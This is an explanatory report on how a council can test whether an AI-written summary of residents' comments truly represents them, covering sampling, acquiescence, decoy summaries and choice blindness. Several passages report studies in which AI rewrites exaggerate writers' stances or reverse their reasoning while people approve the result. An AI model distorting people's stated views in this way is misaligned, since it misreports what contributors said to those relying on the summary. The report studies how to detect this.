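With 200 residents, the council can ask everyone. This is the best choice where it is practical, because each person is the authority only on their own comment. With thousands of participants, following up with everyone who doesn't reply to the first email takes a lot of work. A random sample lets the organiser spend more effort on each person and still estimate the overall endorsement rate.

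Sampling by viewpoint protects small groups. Suppose the council asks ten residents from each of the four groups in the street example. In three of the groups, nine out of ten say that the summary reports their view, but only two of the ten with access concerns do. To estimate the overall rate, the council has to weight each group by its size:

(120 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.9 + 38 × 0.2) / 200 = 0.767

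The overall endorsement rate is about 77%, but the rate among residents with access concerns is 20%. The council should publish both. Comparing rates by group works only if someone has already identified the groups. If the AI model that wrote the summary also sorted the comments, it may have overlooked the same people both times, so a person or a separate method should do the sorting.

People who didn't contribute to a summary can say whether it captures their own view, as the second sample in the abortion pilot did. This tests whether the views are shared more widely. The support groups for posterior cortical atrophy broadly agreed that the findings matched their experience, but they couldn't have known whether the researchers had left out something an interviewee said.

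### How often a random sample misses a group

Suppose the council picks 20 of the 200 residents at random. Of the 200, 162 didn't raise access, so the chance that the first person picked is one of them is 162/200. If so, 161 of the remaining 199 didn't raise it either, and so on for 20 picks:

162/200 × 161/199 × … × 143/181 ≈ 0.012

The sample therefore misses all 38 people with access concerns only about 1% of the time. On average it includes about four of them.

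A much smaller group can easily disappear, even from a larger sample. Suppose that 2,000 people contribute, 8 of them share a concern, and the organiser picks 100 at random. Here it is simpler to go through the eight people one by one. The sample leaves out the first with a probability of 1,900/2,000. If it does, it leaves out the second with a probability of 1,899/1,999, and so on:

1,900/2,000 × 1,899/1,999 × … × 1,893/1,993 ≈ 0.66

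About two samples in three contain none of the eight. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the organiser would have to ask about 620 people. Even if all 2,000 contributors answered and only those eight said no, the endorsement rate would be 99.6%, which would hardly reveal the problem. The organiser can instead find the eight through their source statements and ask them directly, which takes far less work.

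### People who don't reply

Member checks often get few replies, and the replies tend to be favourable. For *Perceptions of Factors Influencing Engagement With Health and Well-being Apps*, researchers contacted 6 randomly chosen participants out of 18, and the 2 who replied agreed with the interpretation. In the anorexia study, researchers approached 46 young people and 15 took part. Only 3 of the 15 answered the member check, after up to three attempts to reach them, and all 3 approved. Other studies got more replies. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), 16 of 20 interviewees answered an online questionnaire about the findings, and in *Global Health as “umbrella term”*, 7 of 11 rated their agreement with each finding several months after the interviews. In the study of clinicians, 10 of the 12 participants replied, but 2 of the 12 were also the study's principal investigators and can hardly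 count as independent judges.

People who dislike a summary may not bother to say so. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) similarly warns that its favourable ratings came only from people who had completed the interview. But people can also fail to respond for reasons unrelated to dissatisfaction. In *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors*, 8 of the 33 participants missed the final check because three were ill, three had died and the researchers had lost contact with two. In a heated consultation, the angriest people may be the first to reply.

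The organiser can at least work out how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose the council asks all 200 residents, 80 reply and 72 of them endorse the summary. The rate among those who replied is 90%, but the rate among all 200 could be as low as 36% if everyone else would have said no, or as high as 96% if they would have said yes. Suppose the council instead picks 40 residents at random and telephones them until 36 have answered, and 32 of those endorse the summary. The rate is then 89%, and with the four missing answers it would be between 80% and 90%. A sample of 40 also has a margin of error of roughly ten points, but this is still much better than a range from 36% to 96%.

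Unlike most pollsters, the council knows what the people who didn't reply had originally written. If half of the supporters answered but only a tenth of those with access concerns did, it can contact more people with access concerns. It can also weight the groups by size, though this won't help if the people in each group who dislike the summary are the ones who don't reply.

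## Acquiescence: how much agreement is habit, and how to measure it

Even if every resident answered, acquiescence could still make the endorsement rate too high, because some people agree with almost anything a question asserts. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) refers to more than a hundred studies that found acquiescence, and gives three explanations. Some people are agreeable by temperament and avoid friction. Others assume that whoever wrote the question believes the statement, and defer to someone who seems to know better. Finally, people tend to look first for reasons to agree with a statement, and someone who is tired or in a hurry may stop there.

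An endorsement check gives people all of these reasons to agree. To answer "Does this summary represent you?" properly, a resident has to read a page of text, recall a comment from weeks ago and compare the two, while saying yes takes a second. The council is an authority and would presumably like to hear yes. "Represent" is also loose enough that one familiar sentence can justify a yes, and a summary of 200 comments will contain one for nearly everyone. Some forms make this worse by asking only the people who said no to explain what is wrong, which makes no more work to answer, so the form should give everyone the box for corrections.

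### How large the effect is in surveys

The usual estimate of acquiescence is about 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, takes it from a 1999 review by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick. In ten studies it covered, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, an average of 14% more people expressed a view when asked whether they agreed with it than when asked to choose between it and the opposing view.

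Habitual agreement inflates the endorsement rates of bad summaries more than those of good ones, so a 10-point gap between two wordings doesn't mean every rate is 10 points too high. Suppose 10 of 100 residents would say yes to any summary. If 90% of the other 90 honestly endorse the summary, the council counts 91 endorsements, and the rate is one point too high. If only 30% do, the council counts 37, and the rate is seven points too high. As a result, good and bad summaries look more alike than they are.

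Acquiescence can be much larger on individual questions than on average. Hill and Roberts (2023) asked people in the US and China 53 questions about political facts and rumours, randomly giving each person either the original wording or its reverse. 64% agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about newly found Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed when given the reverse statement. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the effect. It was generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the questions concerned American events that people there had never heard of. Contributors are in a similar position when a council asks them whether a summary reports the whole group fairly.

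The evidence on who acquiesces most is less certain than it first seemed. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among people with strong political views, younger people, and those with less education or weaker numeracy. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, then found a coding error in the data. For 14 people, the survey firm had entered −3105 instead of an education level, and the analysis had treated this as a real value. Without those people, the result for education reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce most.

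That would have contradicted decades of research, so Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. On the panel that Hill and Roberts had used, the gap between the two wordings averaged about 12 points, and the odd result for education appeared again. On a better panel, the gap was about 5 points and was unrelated to education. They conclude that the postgraduate result came from people who were inattentive or had lied about their degrees. Attention checks reduced the problem on the weaker panel but didn't remove it.

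For residents who volunteered a comment about their own street, 5 points is probably a better guess than 12, because they have little reason to pose as someone else. Researchers who test a summariser on cheap paid panels should expect more. But *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), a paper on agree-disagree scales, reports in its abstract that the size of the bias varies between samples and between the things measured, so nobody can subtract a standard amount.

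Krosnick's review found more acquiescence when questions were hard, when people were tired, and when interviews were by telephone rather than face to face. These results fit the effort explanation. The evidence for deference is weaker, since only about half the studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status. However, people who cared little about a topic acquiesced no more than people who cared a lot, which doesn't fit the effort explanation. The council therefore can't assume that strong feelings about the street protect residents from the habit.

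### People judging an AI's reading of their own words

No published study seems to have measured acquiescence towards AI group summaries directly, so its size in an endorsement check must be inferred from surveys. The nearest evidence is in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, by Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 1,800 people using a chatbot that asked open questions, such as what the country's most important problem was. For a third of the participants, the chatbot put the answer into a category and asked for confirmation: "I interpreted your answer as generally being about … Is that correct?" Three human coders later categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question.

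| What the chatbot categorised | Categories that respondents confirmed | Categories that most coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the economy was doing well or badly | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence. They also found that respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers.

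Habit is unlikely to explain all of this agreement. Even if respondents confirmed every category the coders accepted, they must also have confirmed between 58% and 89% of those the coders rejected, far more than we would expect from surveys. Respondents knew what they meant, including what they didn't type, while the coders had only the text. Respondents may also have accepted categories that were only nearly right, since those who rejected a category often chose a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs.

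More worryingly, the respondents' figures stay between 92% and 96%, whether the coders agreed with 91% of the categories or 61%. If endorsement rates vary this little, a council can't learn much from a rate of 95%.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), an AI model summarised an opinion that each participant had just written, and participants could review and edit the summary instead of only confirming it. This suited the experiment, which needed a usable statement for its next part. But leaving a text alone takes even less effort than saying yes, so a council shouldn't take an unedited summary as proof of accuracy.

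### Questions that don't ask for agreement

The simplest remedy is to use what survey researchers call item-specific questions, whose answer options describe the thing people are rating. For example, people rate their health from excellent to bad instead of saying whether they agree that it is excellent, so they have no assertion to agree with.

It also removes an ambiguity. People can disagree with "my health is good" because their health is poor or because it is excellent. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer imagine a man who loves his wife and so disagrees with the statement that he likes her. Similarly, a resident might disagree that a summary "mostly" reports her view because it reports all of it.

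*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) tests the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people across Europe. The researchers scored each question's quality from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's opinions rather than random error or personal habits in using the scale. In one experiment in 23 countries, some people said whether they agreed that their country should admit more immigrants of various kinds, while others chose between admitting many, some, a few or none. When both versions came at the same point in the survey, the agree-disagree questions scored about 0.50 on average and the item-specific ones about 0.76.

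Acquiescence may explain only part of that difference. People also interpret agreement scales differently, and some use "strongly agree" to express how sure they are. Earlier studies had mixed results, but these experiments were larger, and the advantage held across most countries and topics.

One exception was a question about how doctors behave, where the item-specific version did badly and, in many countries, the agree-disagree version did better. The researchers suspect that people didn't know enough about doctors' behaviour to answer. This matters for endorsement checks because better answer options won't help residents judge whether a summary is fair to 199 comments they have never read.

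A council could ask residents, "How much of what you wrote does the summary report correctly?" The answers would be "all of it", "most of it", "some of it", "none of it" and "my view isn't in the summary". People who want to save effort can still choose the first acceptable answer on a screen, so half the residents should see the first four options in the opposite order. If a much larger share of residents choose "all of it" when it comes first, some residents aren't reading the options carefully.

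### Reversed questions and forced choices

Another remedy is to ask half the residents, chosen at random, whether the summary reports their view correctly, and the other half whether it gets their view wrong. Suppose 82% say yes to the first question and 30% to the second, so 70% deny it is wrong. Without acquiescence, the 82% and the 70% should match, apart from chance.

Hill and Roberts recommend averaging the results from the two versions, which gives 76%. Their method assumes that habit raises agreement by the same amount whichever way the question is worded. If we instead assume that 12% of residents say yes to any question, the 70% who denied that the summary is wrong all belong to the remaining 88%, and the endorsement rate in that group is 70/88, or about 80%. The estimates differ by four points because the average counts the habitual yes-sayers as half in favour, while the second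 calculation leaves them out.

Reversed questions have a drawback, because people make more mistakes with negative sentences. A 2005 paper by Saris and colleagues cites an experiment in which people judged whether statements about numbers were true. They got 2% of the affirmative statements wrong and 35% of those with a "not" in them, such as "6 is not an even number". In another experiment, people took 1.7 seconds on average to answer an affirmative question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with two. "Does the summary get your view wrong?" is therefore better than "Does the summary not report your view correctly?". The two questions in a reversed pair also have to be real opposites. The wheelchair user whose objection is missing from the street summary could answer no to both, so the pair also needs the option "my view isn't in the summary".

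An organiser could ask everyone both questions and look for people who say yes to each. This identifies individual yes-sayers, but many people will notice the repetition and make their second answer fit the first.

Participants can't simply agree when they have to choose between two summaries. Those who don't read the summaries will still pick one, often the first, so the organiser has to swap the order for half the participants. Suppose one summary is accurate, the other is deliberately wrong, and 80 of 100 residents choose the accurate one. If everyone who read the summaries chose correctly and the rest guessed, with half of them right, then 40 people guessed and 60 could tell the summaries apart.

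This shows that people can tell the summary from a bad one, which is a low standard. A forced choice is more useful for comparing two serious candidates, such as summaries from different models. Barari and colleagues suggest a related change, in which chatbots show a list of categories with the chatbot's choice preselected. A list should help, but preselecting an answer encourages the same lack of effort as asking a yes-or-no question.

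### How wrong a decoy should be

A decoy summary is a deliberately wrong summary that some contributors see instead of the real one. The share who endorse it shows how often people say yes to a text that doesn't represent them. Unlike a reversed question, a decoy keeps the question's wording and the reading task the same, so it tests the check the organiser plans to run.

The hard part is deciding how wrong to make the decoy. If it is about a swimming pool, no resident can honestly endorse it, but someone who would have skimmed a plausible summary and said yes will notice the pool and say no. Such a decoy catches only people who read nothing at all, so the measured rate of acquiescence is too low. If the decoy instead changes only the claim about deliveries, most residents could honestly say that it reports their view as well as the real summary does.

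Something in between works better, with the same length, tone and topic as the real summary but the wrong reasons for every group. For the street, it might read:

1. Most residents support the closure.
2. Supporters want more customers for the shops.
3. Some would support it only if the street reopened at weekends.
4. Opponents mainly fear noise at night.
5. Residents want more benches in return.

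None of the 200 residents would find their own reason in this text. A supporter might still honestly endorse it because she thinks it gets her position right, which is the part she cares about. The organiser can estimate how common this is by having careful readers compare the decoy with a random sample of comments and answer the same question for each one. These readers will probably be stricter than the residents, as the coders were in the chatbot study, so the true share is likely to be higher than their estimate.

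Using a genuine summary from another town's consultation would avoid inventing anything, but people in different towns often want similar things. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, for example, simulated people rated another group's policy not far below their own. Some people may also endorse a wrong text because they come to accept its reasons as their own, as in experiments on choice blindness, rather than out of habit.

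### Correcting the endorsement rate

Suppose the council shows the real summary to 100 residents, chosen at random, and the decoy to the other 100. In this invented example, 82 people endorse the real summary and 50 endorse the decoy. Let *a* be the share who say yes to anything. Among everyone else, let *r* be the share who endorse the real summary and *f* the share who honestly endorse the decoy. Then:

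real summary: *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* = 0.82

decoy: *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* = 0.50

The "no" answers make this easier to solve, because they come only from people who judged the text:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = 0.18

(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) = 0.50

Dividing the first line by the second removes *a*:

(1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*) = 0.18/0.50 = 0.36, so *r* = 1 − 0.36(1 − *f*)

The council has two results and three unknowns, so it has to supply a value for *f*.

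| Honest endorsement of the decoy (*f*) | Share who say yes to anything (*a*) | Honest endorsement of the real summary (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 38% | 71% |
| 44% | 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 82% |

Since *a* can't be negative, *f* can't be more than 50%, and *r* must lie between 64% and 82%. The third row uses the 10% from survey research. If residents acquiesce at about that rate, most of those who endorsed this decoy did so honestly, and the council made it too mild. A council with this result should look at the decoy again before concluding that half its residents agree out of habit.

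Chance adds more uncertainty. The difference between the two endorsement rates is 32 points, and its standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.063

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 20 to 44 points. The interval for *r* is wider, because the calculation divides one uncertain number by another. Even if the council knew that *f* was zero, *r* could be anywhere from about 43% to 77%. With 100 people in each group, the council can be confident that residents responded to the content, but it has only a rough idea of how many honestly endorse the summary.

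The formula also assumes that people are just as ready to say yes to the decoy as to the real summary. This assumption fails if the decoy is strange enough to make them start paying attention. The formula also treats acquiescence as all or nothing, although many people probably say yes more easily when a text is roughly right. *r* describes only the people who judged the text. Nobody knows what the habitual yes-sayers, who are half the residents in the first row of the table, would think if they read it properly.

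In a heated consultation, some people may also say no to anything from the council. Suppose 10% do this and *f* is zero. Then 50% say yes to anything and 40% judge the text. The 32-point difference comes entirely from that 40%, so *r* is 0.32/0.40, or 80%, instead of 64%. A small group who always say no can change *r* as much as the choice of decoy does.

It is therefore best to publish both raw endorsement rates, their difference, and a range for *r* with the assumed values of *f*. None of these figures shows whether the 18 residents who rejected the real summary mostly shared one viewpoint.

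### Showing people a false summary

Showing people a decoy summary means telling them something false about what their neighbours think, just after they have trusted the council with their opinions. Someone may photograph the decoy and post it as the council's real summary. Others may close the page before learning it was false, and go on believing it.

It is hard to say how long such a belief would last, but the experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Participants had a short conversation with a chatbot that posed as a party member and took a position on a political issue. Most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers followed up at least four weeks later. But people whose chatbot had posed as a member of their own party and disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own position. A conversation is probably more persuasive than a page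 of text, but a council's summary might carry more authority than a chatbot.

The council can avoid most of the deception by telling everyone beforehand that some residents will see a summary with deliberate errors. People will then read more carefully and endorse both texts less often. The comparison remains valid as long as both groups get the same warning, but the result applies only to checks that include one. An organiser who wants to know how people respond without a warning has to deceive them, and should get an ethics review first.

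The council should debrief people on the next screen, before they can leave with the wrong impression. It should tell them plainly that the text was wrong, explain why it was used, show them the real summary, and let them rate and correct it. These later ratings should be left out of the comparison, because the debriefing will have made people suspicious. The council should also send the explanation to everyone who opened the decoy but didn't finish. People who endorsed the decoy may feel tricked, so the council should make clear that many people do this and that nobody is judging individual answers.

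Some errors, such as an invented threat or a hostile view attributed to a religious group, don't belong in a decoy. The council can also show the decoy to fewer people. If 150 residents see the real summary and 50 see the decoy, half as many people read something false. The same endorsement rates would still give a difference of 32 points, but the margin of error would grow from 12 points to 15. If 50 people still seems too many, a reversed question can measure acquiescence without a false text.

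### Why simulated contributors don't solve the problem

Asking an AI model to play the residents would avoid deceiving anyone, and a model doesn't get tired, but models have response habits of their own. Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o, on questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, and worded each question in several ways. One neutral question, for example, was whether a contract clause was valid or void. The other versions were whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

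In English, the models said "yes, it is valid" less often than they chose "valid" in the neutral form, the opposite of acquiescence in people. Moving from the neutral form to a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option, such as "void", by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. A tendency to disagree doesn't explain this, because four of the five models still leaned towards "no" when asked "Do you disagree?", where "no" meant that they agreed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

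The study's results may not apply to simulated residents, because it used only legal texts and questions with right answers, and nobody asked the models to play a person. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that simulated residents acquiesce as real ones do. A decoy tested on simulated residents would measure the model's response habits, so the resulting value of *a* couldn't correct an endorsement rate from real people. A lean towards "no" wouldn't make the simulated residents stricter judges, because it has nothing to do with the content of the summary.

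Simulated residents also can't know what a comment's author meant but didn't write, and that knowledge is a reason to ask the contributors themselves. A model can still help prepare a decoy by comparing a draft with all 200 comments and flagging any claims that happen to report a comment correctly, so that a person can change them before a resident sees them.

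## Why contributors approve text that changes their view

A decoy summary helps the council estimate how many residents say yes to almost anything. But residents who read carefully can also approve a text that changes what they said. For example, a resident might write, "I suppose I'd support it, as long as my mother's carer can still park." If the summary reports her view as "strong support for the closure, provided that essential access continues", she might confirm that this is correct, even though it has changed "I suppose" to "strong support" and replaced the carer's parking with "essential access".

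A contributor who approves a summary that changes her view may have agreed out of habit, missed the change, or noticed it and accepted it because the summary is better worded than her comment. Rewording the approval question helps with habit, but it does little when she has compared the two texts and prefers the inaccurate one.

### Accepting a change because the text reads better

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely people check an AI's version of their views. The 1,501 participants, all UK adults, each responded to three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the list or the full text, and the researchers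 asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. When choosing a paragraph to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, with no preference in the rest. They had already written their own, so they weren't just saving effort. In about half the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better.

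Another 10,017 people then read the paragraphs and described the writers, without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison left out AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI version than in their own words. They also seemed less angry and more optimistic.

These shifts are too small for anyone to object to in a single paragraph. But all three AI models in the study produced similar shifts, so they wouldn't cancel out across many paragraphs. The averages also understate the effect on writers who sounded unsure. Their paragraphs gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, compared with less than 3 for writers who already sounded sure. A resident who writes "I suppose" is therefore among the people whose view is likely to change most.

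Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions. The impressions were less accurate when readers saw the AI version, which suggests that the AI paragraphs weren't correcting for writers who had understated their views. Most writers also didn't want to seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of that effect at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

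In a follow-up study with 669 people, warnings about how AI affects writing did not reliably change how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. Some writers had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing. One group read that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, a second read that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, and a third read both messages. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect. Warnings that point to a particular sentence might work better than these, which described a general tendency.

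Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance had no clear effect. The researchers had more success when they had the model write several paragraphs and used two scoring models to pick the one closest to the stance in the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. An organiser who compares two summaries by their endorsement rates could therefore choose the less faithful one.

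People can be satisfied with a text even when they know it doesn't sound like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI model. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without AI. Their essays were also more often neutral, whereas the UK writers came across as more extreme. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

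Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise student essays from 2021, in some cases only to correct the grammar. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The corrected version still concluded that America wasn't ready, but it reversed the reason, saying that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". An author who checked only the conclusion would probably have approved this version.

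Residents have less reason than the UK writers to like polished text. The writers were choosing a paragraph to represent their own views, so they benefited from sounding well informed, while a resident gains little from a fluent account of 200 people's views. But residents also expect the summary to represent them only partly, so a resident who reads "strong support" can assume that it refers to her neighbours. The UK writers couldn't attribute a difference to other people's views, and they still left three-quarters of the paragraphs unedited.

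The direction of the change may be different in a group summary. In Canada, for example, Mahajan found that the official summaries softened some of what people said. But as in the UK result, people's approval is probably a poor way to detect such shifts.

### Failing to notice a change

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the thing you chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had.

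People also miss changes to their own moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 statements. The researchers then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements and left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

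Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversals when the statements were general principles and 49% when they concerned current issues. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Those with stronger opinions on a statement noticed more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment that comes closest to having people approve a wrong summary. During the 2010 Swedish election, the researchers secretly altered 113 people's answers to a survey on 12 political issues. When participants had to explain the altered answers, they corrected only 22% of them. The researchers then added up all the answers to show which side each person favoured. For 92% of participants, the total put them in the opposite political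 camp, and all of them accepted it as their own. They had watched the researchers add up the answers, so once they had accepted the individual answers, they had little reason to dispute the total.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment with 56 people in Buenos Aires before a presidential election. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers, but nobody who had a preferred candidate accepted a total that favoured the other candidate. In a larger online version, the researchers asked people directly whether they wanted to change the answers on the screen. People left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers as they were, although they felt less confident about them than about their real answers.

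These experiments suggest that many residents could miss even a reversal of their view, at least if they can't see their original comment. People rejected a wrong overall result in Argentina but accepted one in Sweden, so it is unclear how many residents would object to a summary that put them on the wrong side of the street closure. A smaller change, such as one to their reasons or conditions, is probably even easier to miss. It would distort each person's view less, but could still affect what the council does about parking or deliveries.

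Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with AI text. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked for their reasons. In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants didn't say anything was wrong. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

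The participants were judging unfamiliar text, not their own opinions. Many of their choices were probably close to random, since they matched earlier raters' choices only 56% of the time. Participants also couldn't see the two responses side by side while explaining their choice. A resident checking a claim about her own street has a real opinion to compare it with, so we can't use the 91% to estimate how many residents would miss an error.

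In all these experiments, the researchers also told people that the altered item was their own choice. Residents in an endorsement check aren't told this, so they should find it easier to object. But they expect the summary to represent their views only partly, which makes objecting harder, because a claim that doesn't match a resident's comment may report someone else's.

Some people notice a change but don't mention it. In Wu's experiment, 11 people objected to at least one swap, and another nine described the swapping afterwards without objecting to any. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that this is common. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs and reported 56% of 328 swaps at the time. When later shown all the pairs, they picked out more than four in five of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also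 widened at those swaps, which usually indicates surprise or arousal.

Ten of the 41 people had reported nothing during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Others assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Swapped pictures are probably easier to spot than changed wording, so this result doesn't show that people notice most changes in a text. But residents could make similar excuses, such as thinking AI summaries are supposed to sound like this or that they have misremembered their own comments. The council should therefore tell them that the summary may contain mistakes and that reporting one is helpful.

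### Wording that fits everyone

A text can get undeserved approval without misreporting anyone. In the Barnum effect, people accept a vague description as specific to them. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in 1949 by giving 39 students what they believed were individual personality profiles. The students rated the profiles about 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, but Forer had given them all the same text, taken largely from an astrology book.

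A summary of the street consultation could be just as vague: "Residents want a safe and pleasant street, but some have questions about how the changes would affect them." All 200 residents could endorse this. The wheelchair user would assume the "questions" were about her access, and the shopkeeper would assume they were about his trade. A more specific summary might well get a lower endorsement rate, because residents would have more claims to disagree with.

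Forer's students thought that the profile described them alone, while residents know that the summary covers everyone, so residents are less likely to be impressed by how well it fits them. They also wouldn't be mistaken to endorse the vague sentence, since it is true, but the councillor who reads it learns nothing about access, deliveries or trade.

Flattering wording may also help a text win approval. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a choice blindness study, researchers gave people false feedback on their political answers, which made them see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily. The paper notes that the feedback was positive and that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". Similarly, a resident who supports the closure only on certain conditions may prefer being called "open-minded" to "undecided", although the council would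 not learn her conditions from either word.

Vague sentences are fairly easy to find without asking contributors. An organiser can mark every sentence in the summary that someone could have written without reading any comments. A sentence about the closure itself is also worth rechecking if both supporters and opponents endorse it. They may really agree, or the wording may avoid the point on which they differ.

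### What interviewees do when researchers return the findings

Member checking is the established practice closest to an endorsement check, and it usually produces few corrections. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 31 women could check the transcripts of their focus groups. Seven did, and four of them gave minor feedback that did not affect the analysis.

For *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors*, researchers sent older people a summary after each of three interviews. Someone felt misinterpreted only once. In a final check, all 25 people who took part recognised themselves in the researchers' descriptions, though some added details.

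The researchers may have understood people well, or people may have been too polite or too busy to object. Nobody can tell which from the reply figures alone. Thomas (2017), in *Feedback from research participants*, reviewed published work that mentioned member checks and found little evidence that they improved the findings. Thomas considers them more useful for getting approval to use someone's quotations or case study, and where researchers can't guarantee anonymity.

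Birt and colleagues take a more favourable view but share some of the doubts. They cite a concern that participants may simply accept a researcher's account, much as patients accept a doctor's treatment decision. Some researchers also object that an analysis of many interviews moves too far from any one person's account for that person to check it. Birt and colleagues reply that if findings are meant to change practice, people should still be able to see their own experience in them.

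Birt and colleagues also warn that participants asked to check the combined findings may feel "isolated and unheard" if they can't find their own experience there. They advise researchers to decide beforehand how they will handle objections, and whether they have the time and money to redo the analysis. A council that plans to publish its summary the day after the check would have little time to use the answers. Birt and colleagues' own four-page report to participants included illustrative quotes and empty spaces for comments.

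Participants may contribute more if they are asked to do more than approve a text. For *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, researchers invited six people they had interviewed to help with the analysis, using coloured markers and construction paper to show how ideas were connected. The sessions led the researchers to revise concepts that didn't match participants' experience and to merge ideas that overlapped. This is only one small study, and the researchers' openness to changing their minds may have mattered as much as the method.

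In member checking, as in checking a group summary, people compare a text about many people with their own experience and don't expect to find every detail. But its low correction rates are hard to apply to AI summaries, for two reasons. Interviewees have usually met the researchers and may not want to offend them, whereas few residents will worry about offending an AI model. The researchers had also worked closely with the interviews, so their findings may have contained fewer errors. A low rate of corrections is therefore weak evidence that an AI summary is accurate.

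### Asking about the change itself

Choice blindness experiments work only while the original is out of sight, so the council should show each resident her own comment beside the claim meant to report it. She is much more likely to notice the difference if she sees "I suppose I'd support it" next to "strong support". This takes more preparation than showing everyone the same page, because someone has to match comments with claims.

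People can prefer the smoother text even when they see both, so the question should also ask how the texts differ. It could ask, "Compared with your comment, does this claim make you sound more in favour of the closure, less in favour, or about the same?" Another question could ask whether the claim leaves out a condition. The UK writers approved paragraphs that exaggerated their views, but they objected to exaggeration when the researchers asked about it directly. Specific questions may therefore bring out objections that a request for approval doesn't, although this still needs testing.

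Asking residents how sure they are about each claim could help too. In Argentina, people were less sure of the altered answers even when they didn't correct them. If residents say that one claim reports their view but are much less sure about it than about the others, the council should compare that claim with their comments.

The resident may answer that the claim makes her sound more in favour than her comment did, but that she is happy with it. Her approval is a good reason to keep the wording if the text is a group statement for residents to sign. But if the text is a report of what people wrote, the council should change "strong support" to wording closer to her comment. She can submit a new comment if her view has changed.

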